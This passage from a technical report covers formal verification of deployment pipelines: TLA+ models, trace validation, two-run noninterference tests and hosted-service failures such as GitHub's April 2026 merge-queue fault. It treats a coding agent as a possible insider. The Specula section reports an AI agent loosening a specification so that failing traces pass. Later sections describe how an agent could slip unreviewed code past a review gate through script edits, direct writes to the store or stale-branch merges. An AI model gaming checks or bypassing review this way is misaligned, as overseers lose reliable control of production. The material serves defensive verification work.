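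Danjou accepts that TLC will miss bugs in the interaction between modelled and unmodelled features. In the model, merging only moves pull requests into the set `merged`. Git actually computes new files when it merges, and TLC cannot detect a fault in that step, such as GitHub's merge failure of April 2026. The model has no variable for approvals or for the content of a pull request, so it cannot express either part of the claim about the review gate. If a team requires approval through a merge condition, the omitted re-check is the step that would detect a withdrawn approval.

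### Two smaller TLA+ models

Wayne's *Modeling Zero-Downtime Deployments with TLA+* covers the last stage, a rollout to three servers behind a load balancer. Its two invariants require that all servers customers can reach run the same version and that at least one of them is not being updated. Wayne's first repair leaves one server reachable while all three update, which violates the second invariant when the reachable server updates. The design that works updates two servers while customers use the third, switches customers to the updated pair, and then updates the third. Checking a further condition on the end of the run showed that this design never put the third server back behind the load balancer.

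Aviator, which sells a competing merge queue, modelled three pull requests and required each to end up merged or blocked. Once the model enforced the queue order, TLC found that one pull request with failing tests held up every pull request behind it. Aviator fixed this by removing blocked pull requests from the queue.

These are all trace properties. Wayne's model records whether a server has updated but not which image it runs, so a rollout of an unapproved image would satisfy both invariants.

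### Access rights across a whole pipeline

In *Composing Patterns to Construct Secure Systems*, Rimba, Zhu and colleagues modelled a continuous deployment pipeline on AWS from commit to production. They built it from individually verified design fragments, which are standard security patterns rewritten for platforms that use capabilities. They combine the fragments using four operations: connecting two components, disconnecting them, creating a component and deleting one. They have not proved that a combination of secure fragments is always secure, so they also check the composed design.

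The Serscis Access Modeller checks access by working out which components could ever obtain a capability for which others. It assumes that trusted components behave as specified, while untrusted ones may call anything they can reach and pass on any capability they hold. For example, it can check the rule that only the image builder may have access to the store of checksums.

In the first design, the build server Jenkins had access to the code, credentials, configuration and images, so the whole pipeline depended on trusting it. The final design puts an authentication service in front of the code, credentials and configuration, moves image building to a separate trusted service, and isolates testing from production. This design satisfies its rules even if an attacker controls Jenkins. When Rimba and colleagues connected a test machine to the production database as a check, the tool flagged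 the connection.

Even without access, Jenkins can still influence the image, because it calls the image builder and passes it the files to build. A compromised Jenkins could pass altered source code, and the builder would record a correct checksum for the resulting image. When the release manager compares checksums, a match shows that nobody changed the image after the build, but not that the image came from reviewed code. The text removes Jenkins's exemption from the ban on reaching the code, but one of the printed rules still includes it, so that rule would not detect Jenkins regaining access.

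The tool cannot model timing or the removal of a component while the system runs, and the analysis relies on AWS's security mechanisms working correctly. Rimba and colleagues acknowledge that a property that holds in the design may fail in the code, for instance if the implementation exposes information that the design abstracted away.

### Forbidden flows in small programs

*An Application of Alloy to Static Analysis for Secure Information Flow* (Shaffer, 2008) is closer to noninterference, but it analyses small programs instead of pipelines. Shaffer built a "security domain model" that follows information through a program. The user first translates the program by hand into a simple language with assignments, branches, loops, a shared file, a clock, and devices at three levels of secrecy. A compiler turns the result into an Alloy model, and the Alloy analyser searches the model's runs up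 to a bounded length.

The model gives every value a secrecy label and records which earlier states influenced it. In one example, a program reads a high-secrecy value, sets a variable to 0 or 1 depending on that value, and writes the variable to a low-secrecy device. The analyser reports the flow even though the program never copies the high value. It also detects two kinds of covert channel. In one, a low user finds a shared file full because a high user filled it. In the other, a low user reads the clock before and after a high user's operation.

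Labels make it possible to check single runs instead of comparing pairs of runs, which suits Alloy. The two checks are not equivalent, though. If a high user fills the file in every run, the low user learns nothing, yet Shaffer's rule still counts this as a channel. Shaffer did not show that programs passing the check satisfy noninterference, or that the hand-translated version is faithful to the original program, and left both to future work. The analysis covers only one iteration of each loop. Finding the file channel in an 11-statement program took 49 seconds, and analysis time grew exponentially with program size.

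Shaffer's trusted subjects are allowed to lower a value's label after filtering it. If the labels marked unreviewed content instead of secrets, these subjects would serve as the review gate.

### The missing noninterference proof

There appears to be no published proof of noninterference for a deployment pipeline. The work closest in topic, *Build Code is Still Code* (2026), treats build automation as code and models its information permissions.

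One obstacle is that most languages for describing infrastructure have no formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what a file in the language does. *An Overview of the Decentralized Reconfiguration Language Concerto-D through its Maude Formalization* (2024) names only two earlier formal semantics for system configuration languages, one for SmartFrog, which is no longer maintained, and one for a subset of Puppet.

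Extending an existing model would also take a lot of work. Two copies of Mergify's model would have up to 219 billion pairs of states, even before anyone added approvals, content and the observers' views that noninterference requires.

### What an omission can hide

Some omissions remove a behaviour from the model. Mergify's model, for example, cannot produce a faulty merge, so checking any property of the model cannot reveal one. Other omissions remove a cause but keep all its possible effects. In Aviator's model, tests pass or fail nondeterministically, which covers every reason a real test might fail. This kind of omission is safe when checking the content rule but unsafe when checking noninterference, as with the open rollout order in the four-trace example.

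The parts of a pipeline that a model omits can hide a forbidden flow only if the agent can change one of them without review, directly or indirectly, and production depends on the same part or another omitted part. Checking each part separately can miss a flow that passes through several of them. For example, production may never read a certain cache, but a nightly job may copy the cache into a registry that production does read.

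| What the model omits | Can it hide unapproved content in production? | Can it hide influence by unreviewed content? |
|---|---|---|
| How long steps take | No, if the model lets them happen at any time | Yes, if unreviewed activity can delay or trigger a release |
| States in the middle of an update | Yes | Yes |
| Outside services | Yes, if they can alter or replace an artefact | Yes, if unreviewed content can affect their answers |
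| Credentials | Yes, if their holder can bypass the gate | Yes, if the agent can obtain or misuse them |
| The pipeline's power to change itself | Yes | Yes, if some changes need no review |
| A compiler whose exact version a reviewed file fixes | Yes, if the compiler is faulty | No |
| Logs that nothing reads | No | No |

The intermediate states of an update are easy to overlook because the configuration files describe only the start and the end. In *Analyzing Infrastructure as Code to Prevent Intra-update Sniping Vulnerabilities*, Lepiller, Piskac and colleagues studied CloudFormation, an AWS tool that takes a description of the desired infrastructure and makes the necessary changes, many of them in parallel. Suppose a public service returns harmless data, and an update makes it return private data but also adds a login check. The service is secure before and after the update, but if the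 new code is deployed before the login check, anyone can read the private data for seconds to minutes.

The same weakness can let untrusted data in. An update might create a function that reads from a new storage bucket whose name an attacker has already taken. CloudFormation may connect the function to the attacker's bucket before it detects the conflict and rolls back the update. Lepiller and colleagues reproduced update vulnerabilities of this kind on AWS and Google Cloud. Their tool, Häyhä, combines the possible intermediate states into one graph and reports any resource with too little protection. The graph may contain connections that never exist at the same time, which can cause false alarms.

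None of the three TLA+ models represents credentials. In Mergify's, a pull request can enter `merged` only through the queue's own actions, whereas in a real repository anyone with a suitable access token may be able to write to the main branch directly. Rimba and colleagues' model represents such tokens as capabilities, so it can be used to detect a path around the gate that the TLA+ models cannot express.

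A pipeline's power to change itself is harder to include, because a TLA+ specification has a fixed next-state relation while a real pipeline follows scripts that live in the repository. The four-part model can represent this with one more variable:

```
Edit    == \E s \in Scripts :
             script' = s /\ UNCHANGED <<proposed, approved, live>>
Release == \E c \in approved :
             live' = {Build(script, c)}
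             /\ UNCHANGED <<proposed, approved, script>>
```

`Build(script, c)` is the result of running the current script on change `c`. The original script leaves the change as it is, but other scripts may alter it. TLC can now find a violation of `live \subseteq approved` in four steps: the agent proposes a change, the reviewer approves it, the agent edits the script, and the release step installs the result. Without the variable `script`, the invariant holds.

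The modeller still has to decide which files count as the script. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories, choosing one file in each that a reviewer might approve, usually a workflow file. Of the 542 commits that changed any file the resulting run reads, 296 (55 percent) left the approved file untouched. One repository accounts for 130 of these, and without it the share is 44 percent. The share was highest, at 145 of 184, where the workflow deploys from separate infrastructure definitions and templates. A model that included only the approved file would miss all 296 changes. Hossen counted only files in the repository, so these figures exclude changes to runner images, package registries, third-party actions, cloud state and secrets, any of which can change what a run does without a commit.

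## Testing whether the code follows the model

A model can also misdescribe the parts it includes. Danjou corrected Mergify's specification by hand, and somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the code changed. Conformance checking replaces some of this manual work with tests. MongoDB (2025) distinguishes two methods: trace checking (also called trace validation), which looks for runs of the code that the model doesn't allow, and test generation, which looks for runs of the model that the code can't follow.

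### Checking recorded runs

Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe trace validation for Java programs. It has four steps:

1. Engineers add logging calls at the points where the program completes something that counts as one step in the model, such as sending a message or releasing a lock.
2. They run the program. Each process logs the time, the changes to the model's variables and, if known, the name of the model's step.
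3. A script merges the logs into one sequence.
4. TLC searches the model for a behaviour that matches the whole sequence.

For the last step, engineers write a version of the model that can only move as the log dictates. In the four-part pipeline, the release step would become:

```
TraceRelease == /\ line <= Len(Log)
                /\ Log[line].event = "Release"
                /\ live' = {Log[line].change}
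                /\ line' = line + 1
                /\ Release
```

`Log` is the merged log, and `line` is the number of the next entry to match. The third condition takes the installed change from the log, and the last requires the original model to permit the step. If the real release step installed a change that nobody approved, TLC cannot match that entry, so validation fails.

Logs are often incomplete because a value is too large to record or the program holds it only in encrypted form. Let *S* be the set of finite behaviours the model allows and *T* the set of behaviours the log could describe, allowing any possible value where the log has none. The log passes if *S* ∩ *T* is not empty. Checking this can require a large search. Cirstea and colleagues validated a 73-entry log of a commit protocol with 12 participants. With full information, TLC explored 74 states. With only event names,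 it explored 2.5 million states, or 27,000 when it followed one candidate behaviour to the end before trying another.

A sparse log may also pass when it should fail. If the pipeline's log records that a release happened but not what it installed, `TraceRelease` omits the third condition. TLC then picks some approved change and accepts the log, even if the real release step installed an unapproved change.

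When validation fails, TLC can show the longest behaviour that matches the start of the log, but someone still has to work out whether the fault is in the program, the model or the logging. *OmniLink* (2026), a validation tool for concurrent systems, does not assume that any of the three is correct and reports a failure whenever one is inconsistent with the others.

### MongoDB's two experiments

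Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (*eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, 2020) tried both methods at the database company MongoDB. For trace checking, they chose an existing TLA+ specification of how a group of database servers learns which writes are permanent. They added logging to the C++ server, then ran about 300 handwritten tests and a randomised one on groups of three servers. They used TLC to check the merged logs against the specification, and the logs never matched it.

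The mismatch came from the way leadership passes from one server to another. In the code, the old leader steps down before the new one steps up. The specification was not about elections, so it simplified this to a single step. Davis and colleagues knew about the difference and tried to hide it in the script that converted the logs, but never succeeded. By the time they concluded that the specification needed more detail, they had run out of time.

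Logging was also hard because the server runs many threads and avoids global locks. It took a month to find a way to record all the variables at one moment. The team stopped after ten weeks because most of the work would not carry over to the next specification. Cirstea and colleagues attribute such difficulties to not letting TLC infer missing values and not combining steps of different sizes. The MongoDB team knew in 2020 that partial logging was possible but worried that it would let bugs through.

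The second experiment used test generation on software that synchronises data between mobile devices and a server. When two devices change the same data, the software merges the changes by fixed rules. MongoDB had rewritten the server in Go while the devices still ran C++, and both had to merge changes in the same way. Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating the 21 rules for arrays from C++ into TLA+. TLC crashed when one device swapped two elements while another moved one. The algorithm itself recursed infinitely in this case, and the C++ code had the same bug.

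Hirschhorn then had TLC list every state of a small case, in which three participants each perform one operation on a three-element array. The case has 30,184 states and 4,913 complete runs. A program turned each run into a C++ test that performs the same operations and compares the result with the model's. Together, these tests covered every branch of the merging code, compared with 21 percent for the handwritten tests and 92 percent for millions of fuzzer runs.

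Test generation was easier here because the specification followed the code closely and each test could control every operation. For a distributed server, a test would also have to control the timing of messages and threads. MongoDB's review lists newer tools that do this, including SandTable, which intercepts system calls to make a program follow a chosen path.

### What trace validation has found

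Cirstea and colleagues applied trace validation to several programs, including a key-value store, a termination-detection algorithm and implementations of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent across machines. In every case, they found runs that did not match the specification.

Some mismatches were bugs. In a commit protocol, a manager has to wait until every participant is ready. If an implementation counts "ready" messages instead of recording who sent them, a participant that resends its message after a timeout is counted twice, and the manager may commit too early. A review gate that requires two approvals would have the same bug if it counted approval events instead of reviewers. In other cases the specification was too strict, for instance because it did not let a node send a message to itself. Often the program and the specification merely divided the work into steps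 differently.

The most thorough application of trace validation was to Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which underlies the company's tamper-proof ledger service. CCF uses its own variant of Raft, in which a leader copies entries to follower machines and an entry is committed, or permanent, once a majority has it. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) reports six serious bugs in this protocol. Five could violate its safety guarantees, and one could stop the system from making progress. The team fixed all six before they affected any customers. Model checking and close reading of the code also helped find the bugs, so trace validation does not account for all six.

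One bug allowed a follower to delete committed entries. CCF's developers had changed the meaning of a rejection message to speed up recovery, and a leader could not distinguish a new rejection from an outdated one. The leader might then resend entries from too early a point, and the follower would treat them as a conflict and discard part of its log. Existing tests had triggered this bug without failing an assertion. Trace validation detected it because it compares every logged state with the model.

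Trace validation and model checking together exposed another bug. After a rejection, the code could lower the leader's record of how much of the log a follower had, but the model left that record unchanged. The engineers changed one line of the model to match the code, and a random search of the model then found a run of 34 states in which the leader wrongly treated entries as committed. A test built from that run confirmed the bug in the C++ code. Kuppe writes in *Trace Validation* that about a dozen executions were enough to find two significant data-loss issues in CCF.

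Adding 15 log statements took about a day. Getting most of the traces to validate took two engineer-months, including the time spent extending TLC. A second, simpler specification took about a week. Trace validation now runs as part of CCF's automated checks, so a change that makes the code and the model diverge can show up before release.

Generating the code from the model does not remove the need for such checks. Hackett and Beschastnikh (2025), in *TraceLinking Implementations with Their Verified Designs*, present TraceLink, which automates trace validation for PGo, a compiler that translates one source into both a TLA+ model and a Go program. They found nine bugs:

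- Six were inaccuracies in the models. Two concerned the network, two concerned timeouts, one assumed that servers always detect each other's failures correctly, and one allowed only three possible client requests.
- Two were in the logging.
- One was in the compiler, which swapped the arguments of an operator. The source used the operator the wrong way round, so the two errors cancelled out. The program worked, and the model was wrong.

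Correcting the models did not change the results of model checking them. The list still matters for pipelines because most of the bugs concerned the environment rather than the program's own logic. Hackett and Beschastnikh also found that validation with the basic search strategy caught a known bug in 33 to 87 percent of attempts, depending on the configuration. A single passing log is therefore weak evidence that the code follows the model. TraceLink also misses faults made up entirely of steps the model permits. For example, if a timeout is too short, a server may spend all its time on recovery, although the model allows each recovery.

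Teams that cannot add logging to a system may be able to use the logs it already keeps. In *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking*, Silaş and Crăciun (2026) replay the audit logs of Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, against a specification of which teams may use which parts of a shared cluster. The specification accepts forbidden events and records an alert for each, so checking continues after a violation. They point out that this is policy monitoring, not a check of refinement, and that it does not prove either the implementation or the specification correct.

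### Models written by AI

Writing a model that is close enough to the code for trace validation used to take experts months. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it for eleven systems, from a simple lock to full implementations of Raft. The benchmark first checked that a specification parsed and ran, then scored its conformance as the percentage of the code's logged actions that TLC could replay without error. For the Raft library in etcd, a widely used key-value store, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7.69 percent working directly from the source and 15.38 percent translating the code statement by statement. The other three models' specifications of this library did not reach the conformance test.

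The team later refined the scoring, as SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* explains. The benchmark now splits each trace into windows of a state, an action and the next state. TLC checks each window separately against the specification, so an early mistake no longer keeps later steps from being checked. In spring 2026, the leading models averaged about 46 percent on conformance, although nearly all wrote valid syntax. Many reproduced textbook protocols instead of modeling the code. In ZooKeeper, a coordination service, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Claude Sonnet's specification kept both. The method cannot score an action that never occurs in the traces.

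An agent that can run the code and repair its own specification does much better. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that add the logging, collect the traces, and repair the specification until the traces pass. The paper reports 100 percent conformance on five systems with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 70 percent for a plain coding agent using the same model and 75 percent when that agent also had the standard TLA+ tools. Specula has found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new, at a median cost of $57 per system.

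This loop gives an agent an incentive to make the model too permissive, because every trace fits a model that allows everything. When a trace from the database Kudu did not fit, the agent changed the model so that a follower always overwrote the end of its log. The trace then fit, but the model also allowed a late message to erase committed entries. Specula detects such repairs by checking the repaired model against the protocol's invariants.

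That safeguard would not protect a claim of noninterference. Suppose a pipeline model requires service A to be deployed before service B, but a trace shows the opposite order. An agent can make the trace pass by changing the model to allow either order. Every invariant about approved content still holds, but the model no longer shows that something in the real system decides the order.

### Running the pipeline twice

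Trace validation checks only the runs that engineers record. Even if every possible run matched the model, unreviewed content could still influence production, because trace inclusion does not preserve noninterference. In the four-trace example, the engineer's release step starts with A if *u* is 0 and with B if *u* is 1. The model allows both runs, so every complete and accurate log passes validation.

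Test generation would do better in principle. It would produce four tests, and the release step could not follow "*u* = 0, B then A" or "*u* = 1, A then B". But like the simulation checks, test generation would also reject a secure release step that always uses the same order. In practice, it might miss the leak, because a test has to control the software's choices to make it follow a chosen run. If the test sets the rollout order itself, it bypasses the code that reads *u*.

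A suitable test applies the two-copy check to the real pipeline instead of a model. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) bases its definition of security on such pairs and counts only those in which both runs finish. For the pipeline, the two runs differ only in unreviewed content:

1. Set up a test copy of the pipeline in which A and B have approval, and save a snapshot.
2. Set *u* to 0, run the release, and record everything that production can observe, including the order of the rollouts.
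3. Restore the snapshot, set *u* to 1, and run the release again with no other change.
4. Compare the two records.

With the engineer's release step, A comes before B in the first record and after B in the second. This one pair of runs demonstrates the influence if nothing else could have changed the order. A release step that always starts with A produces identical records.

The unreviewed input must change only after the last approval. If it changes earlier, a reviewer may approve something different, and production may differ between the two runs for a legitimate reason. To test earlier changes, engineers would have to replay the same approvals in both runs and check only for influence that the policy forbids.

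The rest of the starting state also matters. The flawed `Release2` step installs either the newest or the oldest approved change, so a test can expose the flaw only if the snapshot contains at least two approved changes. If it contains only one, the newest and the oldest are the same change, and the test passes.

Fuzzing can search for revealing pairs. *DifFuzz* (2018) runs a program with the same public input and different secrets, then compares resource use, such as execution time or response size. An equivalent for pipelines could detect an unreviewed push that delays a release without changing its content. *DifFuzz* also reports that ordinary fuzzers, which try to reach new code, can be slow to find inputs that expose a large difference. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) applies the two-secret comparison to models extracted automatically from a real processor, so the result does not depend on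 a handwritten hardware model.

### Separating influence from randomness

The comparison is harder if the release step makes random choices or the order depends on which job finishes first. The table shows four possible release steps for the four-trace example.

| How the release step chooses | One pair of runs | Many runs with each value of *u* |
|---|---|---|
| Always A first | Same order | A first every time |
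| A first if *u* = 0, B first if *u* = 1 | Different orders | B first in 0% and 100% of runs |
| Fair coin toss | Different orders half the time | B first in about 50% of runs for both values |
| Fair coin toss if *u* = 0, A first if *u* = 1 | Different orders half the time | B first in about 50% and 0% of runs |

Repeated runs can distinguish the harmless coin toss from the release step in the last row, which lets *u* rule out one order, but a single pair cannot. If ten runs with *u* = 1 all start with A, a fair coin would produce that result only once in 1,024 times.

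A weaker influence takes far more runs to detect. Suppose B goes first in 50 percent of runs when *u* is 0 and in 60 percent when *u* is 1. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, engineers need about 390 runs with each value. If the 60 percent is instead 51 percent, they need about 39,000 with each value. At ten minutes per run, those 78,000 runs would occupy one test pipeline for about a year and a half.

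Counting how often each order occurs can reveal influence that definitions based only on possible runs don't capture. If B goes first in 10 percent of runs for one value of *u* and 90 percent for the other, both orders are possible for both values. The release step therefore satisfies generalised noninterference, even though an attacker who controls *u* can usually get the order they want.

Engineers can reduce the number of runs needed by removing randomness. If the release step draws its order from a random number generator, both runs can start with the same seed. Sharing a seed can cause false alarms, for example if handling a waiting proposal uses one random number and shifts all the later ones. Removing randomness can also hide real influence. If a push slows the rollout of A so that B finishes first, a test with a simulated clock and a fixed job schedule may never show it.

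Other differences come from the test itself. The first run may fill a cache that the second reads, or an outside registry may publish a new version between runs. Restoring the snapshot prevents the first problem if the snapshot includes the cache. Switching between values of *u* in random order keeps changes over time from looking like an effect of *u*. The comparison also has to ignore values that always differ, such as timestamps and job numbers. But *u* could influence any of the ignored values, and a test that ignores all timestamps can't detect a delayed release.

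The test cannot establish noninterference, however many pairs pass. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves this for any black-box analysis, meaning one that uses only a system's inputs and outputs. The theorem needs only two possible inputs on one side and two possible outputs on the other. If an analysis declares a system noninterfering after a series of tests, one can construct a second system that responds identically to those tests but lets the input affect the output in some other case. The analysis would wrongly declare the second system noninterfering too. A release job that misbehaves only when an unreviewed branch has one particular name would be such a system.

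The theorem does not apply to an analysis that examines the code, so engineers can still search their own release script for every place it uses unreviewed content. They can rarely do this for hosted services.

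## Cloud services outside the model

A team can't examine the code of the repository host, build service, image registry and cloud provider that its pipeline depends on, so its model describes them in a line or two or omits them. Unreviewed content can then pass through a service when one step changes something the model has no variable for and a later step carries the effect into production. Whether a check detects this depends on what the abstraction function reads and what the team has assumed about the service.

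### Steps in which nothing seems to happen

The last line of the pipeline model permits steps that leave `proposed`, `approved` and `live` unchanged, and the model places no condition on any other variable. Lamport explains why in *Stuttering Steps* with an example from algebra. The formula *x* + *y* = 1 doesn't rule out other variables, and *z* may have any value. Similarly, a state in TLA+ assigns a value to every possible variable, and a specification that mentions only *v* allows all the others to take any value in any state.

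The model therefore allows new access rights in a cloud account, a replaced image in a registry, and a disabled protection rule, just as it allows health checks and retries. All of these count as steps in which nothing happens. Writing `UNCHANGED` in more places doesn't help, because it restricts only the variables that the author has declared.

### What the abstraction function reads

*A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) describes implementation as logical implication with substitution. An engineer replaces each variable of the model with an expression in the more detailed system's variables, then shows that the detailed system's description implies the resulting formula. The abstraction function supplies these expressions, and in the pipeline the expression for `live` matters most.

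Suppose the detailed system has three variables that the model lacks. `store` is what production holds, `record` is the release step's own note of what it last installed, and `writers` is the set of accounts that may write to the store. A normal release sets `store` and `record` to the same value. Two further steps are possible:

```
Grant == /\ writers' = writers \cup {"agent"}
         /\ UNCHANGED <<proposed, approved, store, record>>
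Write == /\ "agent" \in writers
         /\ \E c \in Changes : store' = {c}
         /\ UNCHANGED <<proposed, approved, record, writers>>
```

An administrator might perform `Grant` so that a coding agent can help during an outage. The table shows which model step each event in one run corresponds to under each of two abstraction functions.

| Event | `store` | `record` | If `live` stands for `store` | If `live` stands for `record` |
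|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes change 1 | {} | {} | `Propose` | `Propose` |
| Reviewer approves it | {} | {} | `Approve` | `Approve` |
| Release step installs it | {1} | {1} | `Release` | `Release` |
| Administrator grants write access | {1} | {1} | nothing happens | nothing happens |
| Agent writes change 2 | {2} | {1} | **no matching step** | nothing happens |

With `store`, the check fails at the last event because change 2 has no approval. With `record`, every check passes. The invariant `live \subseteq approved` holds, the refinement is correct, and the log passes trace validation. Even the two-copy comparison finds no difference, because the agent's writes never reach the record. But production is running unapproved code, and the agent can write directly to the store, which the policy forbids.

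A team could easily choose `record` because it sits in one database, has clean timestamps, and can be read with a single query. To read the store itself, the team has to query the provider or every running machine to find out which image is in use, and the answer comes from another service.

Reading the store still leaves two weaknesses. The alarm comes only when the agent writes, which may be months after it was granted write access. And if the agent writes an older version that was once approved, the event matches `Release`, which may install any approved change. The content rule still holds, but the agent now decides which version is live. Sun and colleagues' step mapping would reject this match because the release step did not perform the write. To detect the grant, the model must include `writers` as a variable and an invariant such as `writers = {"release"}`.

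The choice of abstraction function also depends on what the detailed description contains. If that description leaves out the store and its access rights too, no abstraction function can read them.

### Three ways to treat an outside service

A modeller who includes a service has to decide what it may do. The three common choices are to assume that it behaves as documented, let it do anything, or write a contract for it. How each choice affects the content rule depends on the service. The table shows the effects for a registry that supplies images and a merge service that writes to the main branch.

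| Treatment | Registry | Merge service |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as documented | Rule holds if the documentation is right | Rule holds if the documentation is right |
| May do anything | Rule holds if the release step checks every image's hash | Rule fails unless something checks the result |
| Meets a contract | Rule holds if the registry returns the requested image | Rule holds if each merge adds only the reviewed changes |

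The assumption that a cloud service behaves as documented keeps the model small, but the proof then covers only that case. Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to generate emulators of cloud services from providers' documentation. They argue that providers have strong incentives to keep the documentation complete and up to date, since customers can't use an interface that nobody has described. Such an emulator would save modelling work, but it would reproduce any mistakes in the documentation.

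Real services can also behave differently from what their interfaces suggest. The blog post *The forge said yes and did something else* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) describes a request to the repository host GitLab to merge a change without squashing it (combining its commits into one). GitLab returned a success code but squashed the change anyway. A model in which a success code implies the requested effect would be wrong here. The squashed commit also has a new identifier, so a release rule that checks for approved commit identifiers would not recognise the content.

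Letting the service do anything gives the strongest theorem, when there is one. The modeller allows every variable that the service can write to take any value at any time. For a service that can write to production directly, the content rule then fails at once. For a registry, the release step can defend itself by checking what it receives:

```
Install == \E img \in Images :
             /\ Hash(img) \in approvedHashes
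             /\ live' = {img}
             /\ UNCHANGED <<proposed, approved, approvedHashes>>
```

The registry may return any image, but the release step installs an image only if its hash is on the approved list. The proof therefore no longer depends on the registry returning the correct image, though it still requires that nobody can construct two images with the same hash and that the approved hashes belong to images built from reviewed source code.

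This treatment works less well for noninterference, because letting the modelled service do anything leaves another choice open for the real service to settle. For example, an agent's test jobs might fill the registry's storage quota and cause the upload of an approved image to fail. As with the rollout order, a proof may not carry over to the real registry unless the modeller specifies what the registry's responses may depend on.

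In *Systematic API Testing Through Model Checking and Executable Contracts*, Ribeiro, Mamede and Ferreira (2026) write a contract for each operation of a web service, stating what must hold before and after it. In their example, a service that manages tournaments, a request for a player must return "not found" before the operation that adds that player. Afterwards, the same request must succeed and return the submitted data. A tool generates a first version of the contracts from the service's interface description, and engineers complete the TLA+ model by hand. TLC then lists the reachable states. A program derives sequences of calls that cover the transitions between those states and runs them on the real service.

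The team proves that the pipeline is safe with any service that meets the contract, and uses tests as evidence that the actual service meets it. The tests can't cover every case, and the provider can change the service after they pass. But a failed test shows which assumption of the proof is false.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the generated contracts as deliberately partial. In their tournament example, the TLA+ action for adding a player requires tournaments and enrolments to stay the same, but the contract for that operation checks only the player. A service that added the player and also deleted an enrolment could satisfy every clause of that contract while violating the model. To catch such hidden flows, a contract for a cloud service needs clauses about what an operation must not change, and its author can write these only for resources they know about.

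### GitHub's merge queue on 23 April 2026

Many teams would probably have assumed that GitHub's merge queue behaves as documented. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, the queue creates a temporary branch for each pull request that combines the latest version of the main branch, the changes ahead in the queue, and the pull request's own changes. The required tests run on this branch, and if they pass, GitHub merges it. However, if administrators switch off "Only merge non-failing pull requests", a change that failed its tests can still be merged as part of a group whose last member passed.

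On 23 April 2026, GitHub's merge queue produced wrong merges from 16:05 to 20:43 UTC. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) shows that the company began investigating at 19:50, had identified the cause by 19:58, and reported normal operation at 20:47. At 21:18, the fault was still present in a version of the service for customers with data residency requirements. GitHub closed the incident at 21:43.

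The cause was new code for an unreleased feature. The Stack, citing GitHub's analysis, reports that a feature flag should have kept the code off but did not cover every path to it. The code changed how the queue computed the merge base, the common starting point from which Git compares two versions. Git keeps whatever either side has changed since that point. Suppose the main branch already contains change 1, and a branch with change 2 started before change 1 existed. With the correct base, Git keeps both changes. If the base wrongly includes change 1, Git treats its absence from the branch as a deletion and removes it in the merge.

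The fault affected only squash merges in which the queue grouped more than one pull request, and it caused later merges to undo earlier ones. GitHub first reported that rebasing, another way of merging, was also affected, but later ruled that out. Trunk's *What Happens If a Merge Queue Builds on the Wrong Commit* describes a case in which reviewers had approved a change that added 29 lines and removed 34, but the commit that reached the main branch added 245 and removed 1,137. Trunk sells a competing queue, so it has an interest in presenting the failure as a design fault.

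GitHub's monitoring checked whether merging was available, not whether the merged files were correct, so no alarm went off and the company learned of the problem from its customers. All the original commits were still stored in Git, but GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically. In *The Pulse*, Gergely names Modal and Zipline among the companies affected and describes how engineers searched their history and restored the missing code by hand.

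The final count was 658 repositories and 2,092 pull requests. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, had earlier given a figure of 2,804 pull requests, about 0.07 percent of the more than four million merged that day. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, said the first assessment was intentionally conservative. An engineer at Modal called it dishonest to use such a large denominator. The denominator does include pull requests merged outside the queue, which the fault could not have affected. The percentage does not matter for a proof, because one wrong merge refutes an assumption about all merges.

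The documentation implies two equalities that are usually combined as "what is merged is what was tested". A modeller should write them separately. Let *R* be the current main branch with the reviewed changes applied, *T* the content that the tests ran on, and *M* the content that GitHub merged.

1. *T* = *R*: the tests ran on the right content.
2. *M* = *T*: GitHub merged what the tests ran on.

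Together the two equalities give *M* = *R*, which the content rule requires. On 23 April, *M* differed from *R*, so at least one equality failed. In Trunk's account, the queue built the temporary branch from the wrong starting point, the tests passed because the branch was internally consistent, and GitHub then merged that same branch. If so, the merged content matched the tested content, and it was the first equality that failed. GitHub's published explanation doesn't establish which one failed.

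If Trunk is right, comparing the merged files with the tested ones would have found nothing. A team can detect the problem in either case by computing *R* independently, with an ordinary Git merge on its own machine, and comparing the result with the new main branch.

After a faulty merge, a model like Mergify's would have both pull requests in the set `merged`, as expected, even though the code from one of them is gone. An abstraction function that reads the pull requests' status is wrong in the same way as one that reads the release record.

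The failure also meant that a submitted change could remove other code without reviewers seeing it. Trunk reports that merging a branch 50 commits behind the main branch removed those 50 commits. An agent could therefore have removed code, possibly including security fixes, by submitting a small, harmless change on an old branch. The older the branch, the more code would have disappeared. Nobody is known to have exploited this.

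### A workflow step that changed behind its name

A merge service works on content that the team has reviewed, but build workflows also bring in outside programs. A workflow file on GitHub can call a ready-made step, known as an action, by its repository name and a version tag. The action's maintainers can move that tag to a different commit at any time.

In March 2025, an attacker gained the ability to change `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files a change has touched. More than 23,000 repositories used it. The attacker moved existing version tags to a malicious commit, so existing workflows began running the attacker's code without any edits to their files. The code searched the build machine's memory for passwords and access tokens and printed them in the build log, which anyone could read in public repositories. The incident's identifier is CVE-2025-30066.

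A reviewer who inspected every commit in an affected repository would have found nothing. The extended pipeline model has a variable `script` for the pipeline's own instructions. If `script` held only the text of the workflow file, its value would not have changed. Moving the tag would then be another step that changes nothing in the model, even though the next build does something different. A stolen token with write access can also have the same effect as the administrator's grant in the earlier example, because it lets an outsider change production without passing the gate.

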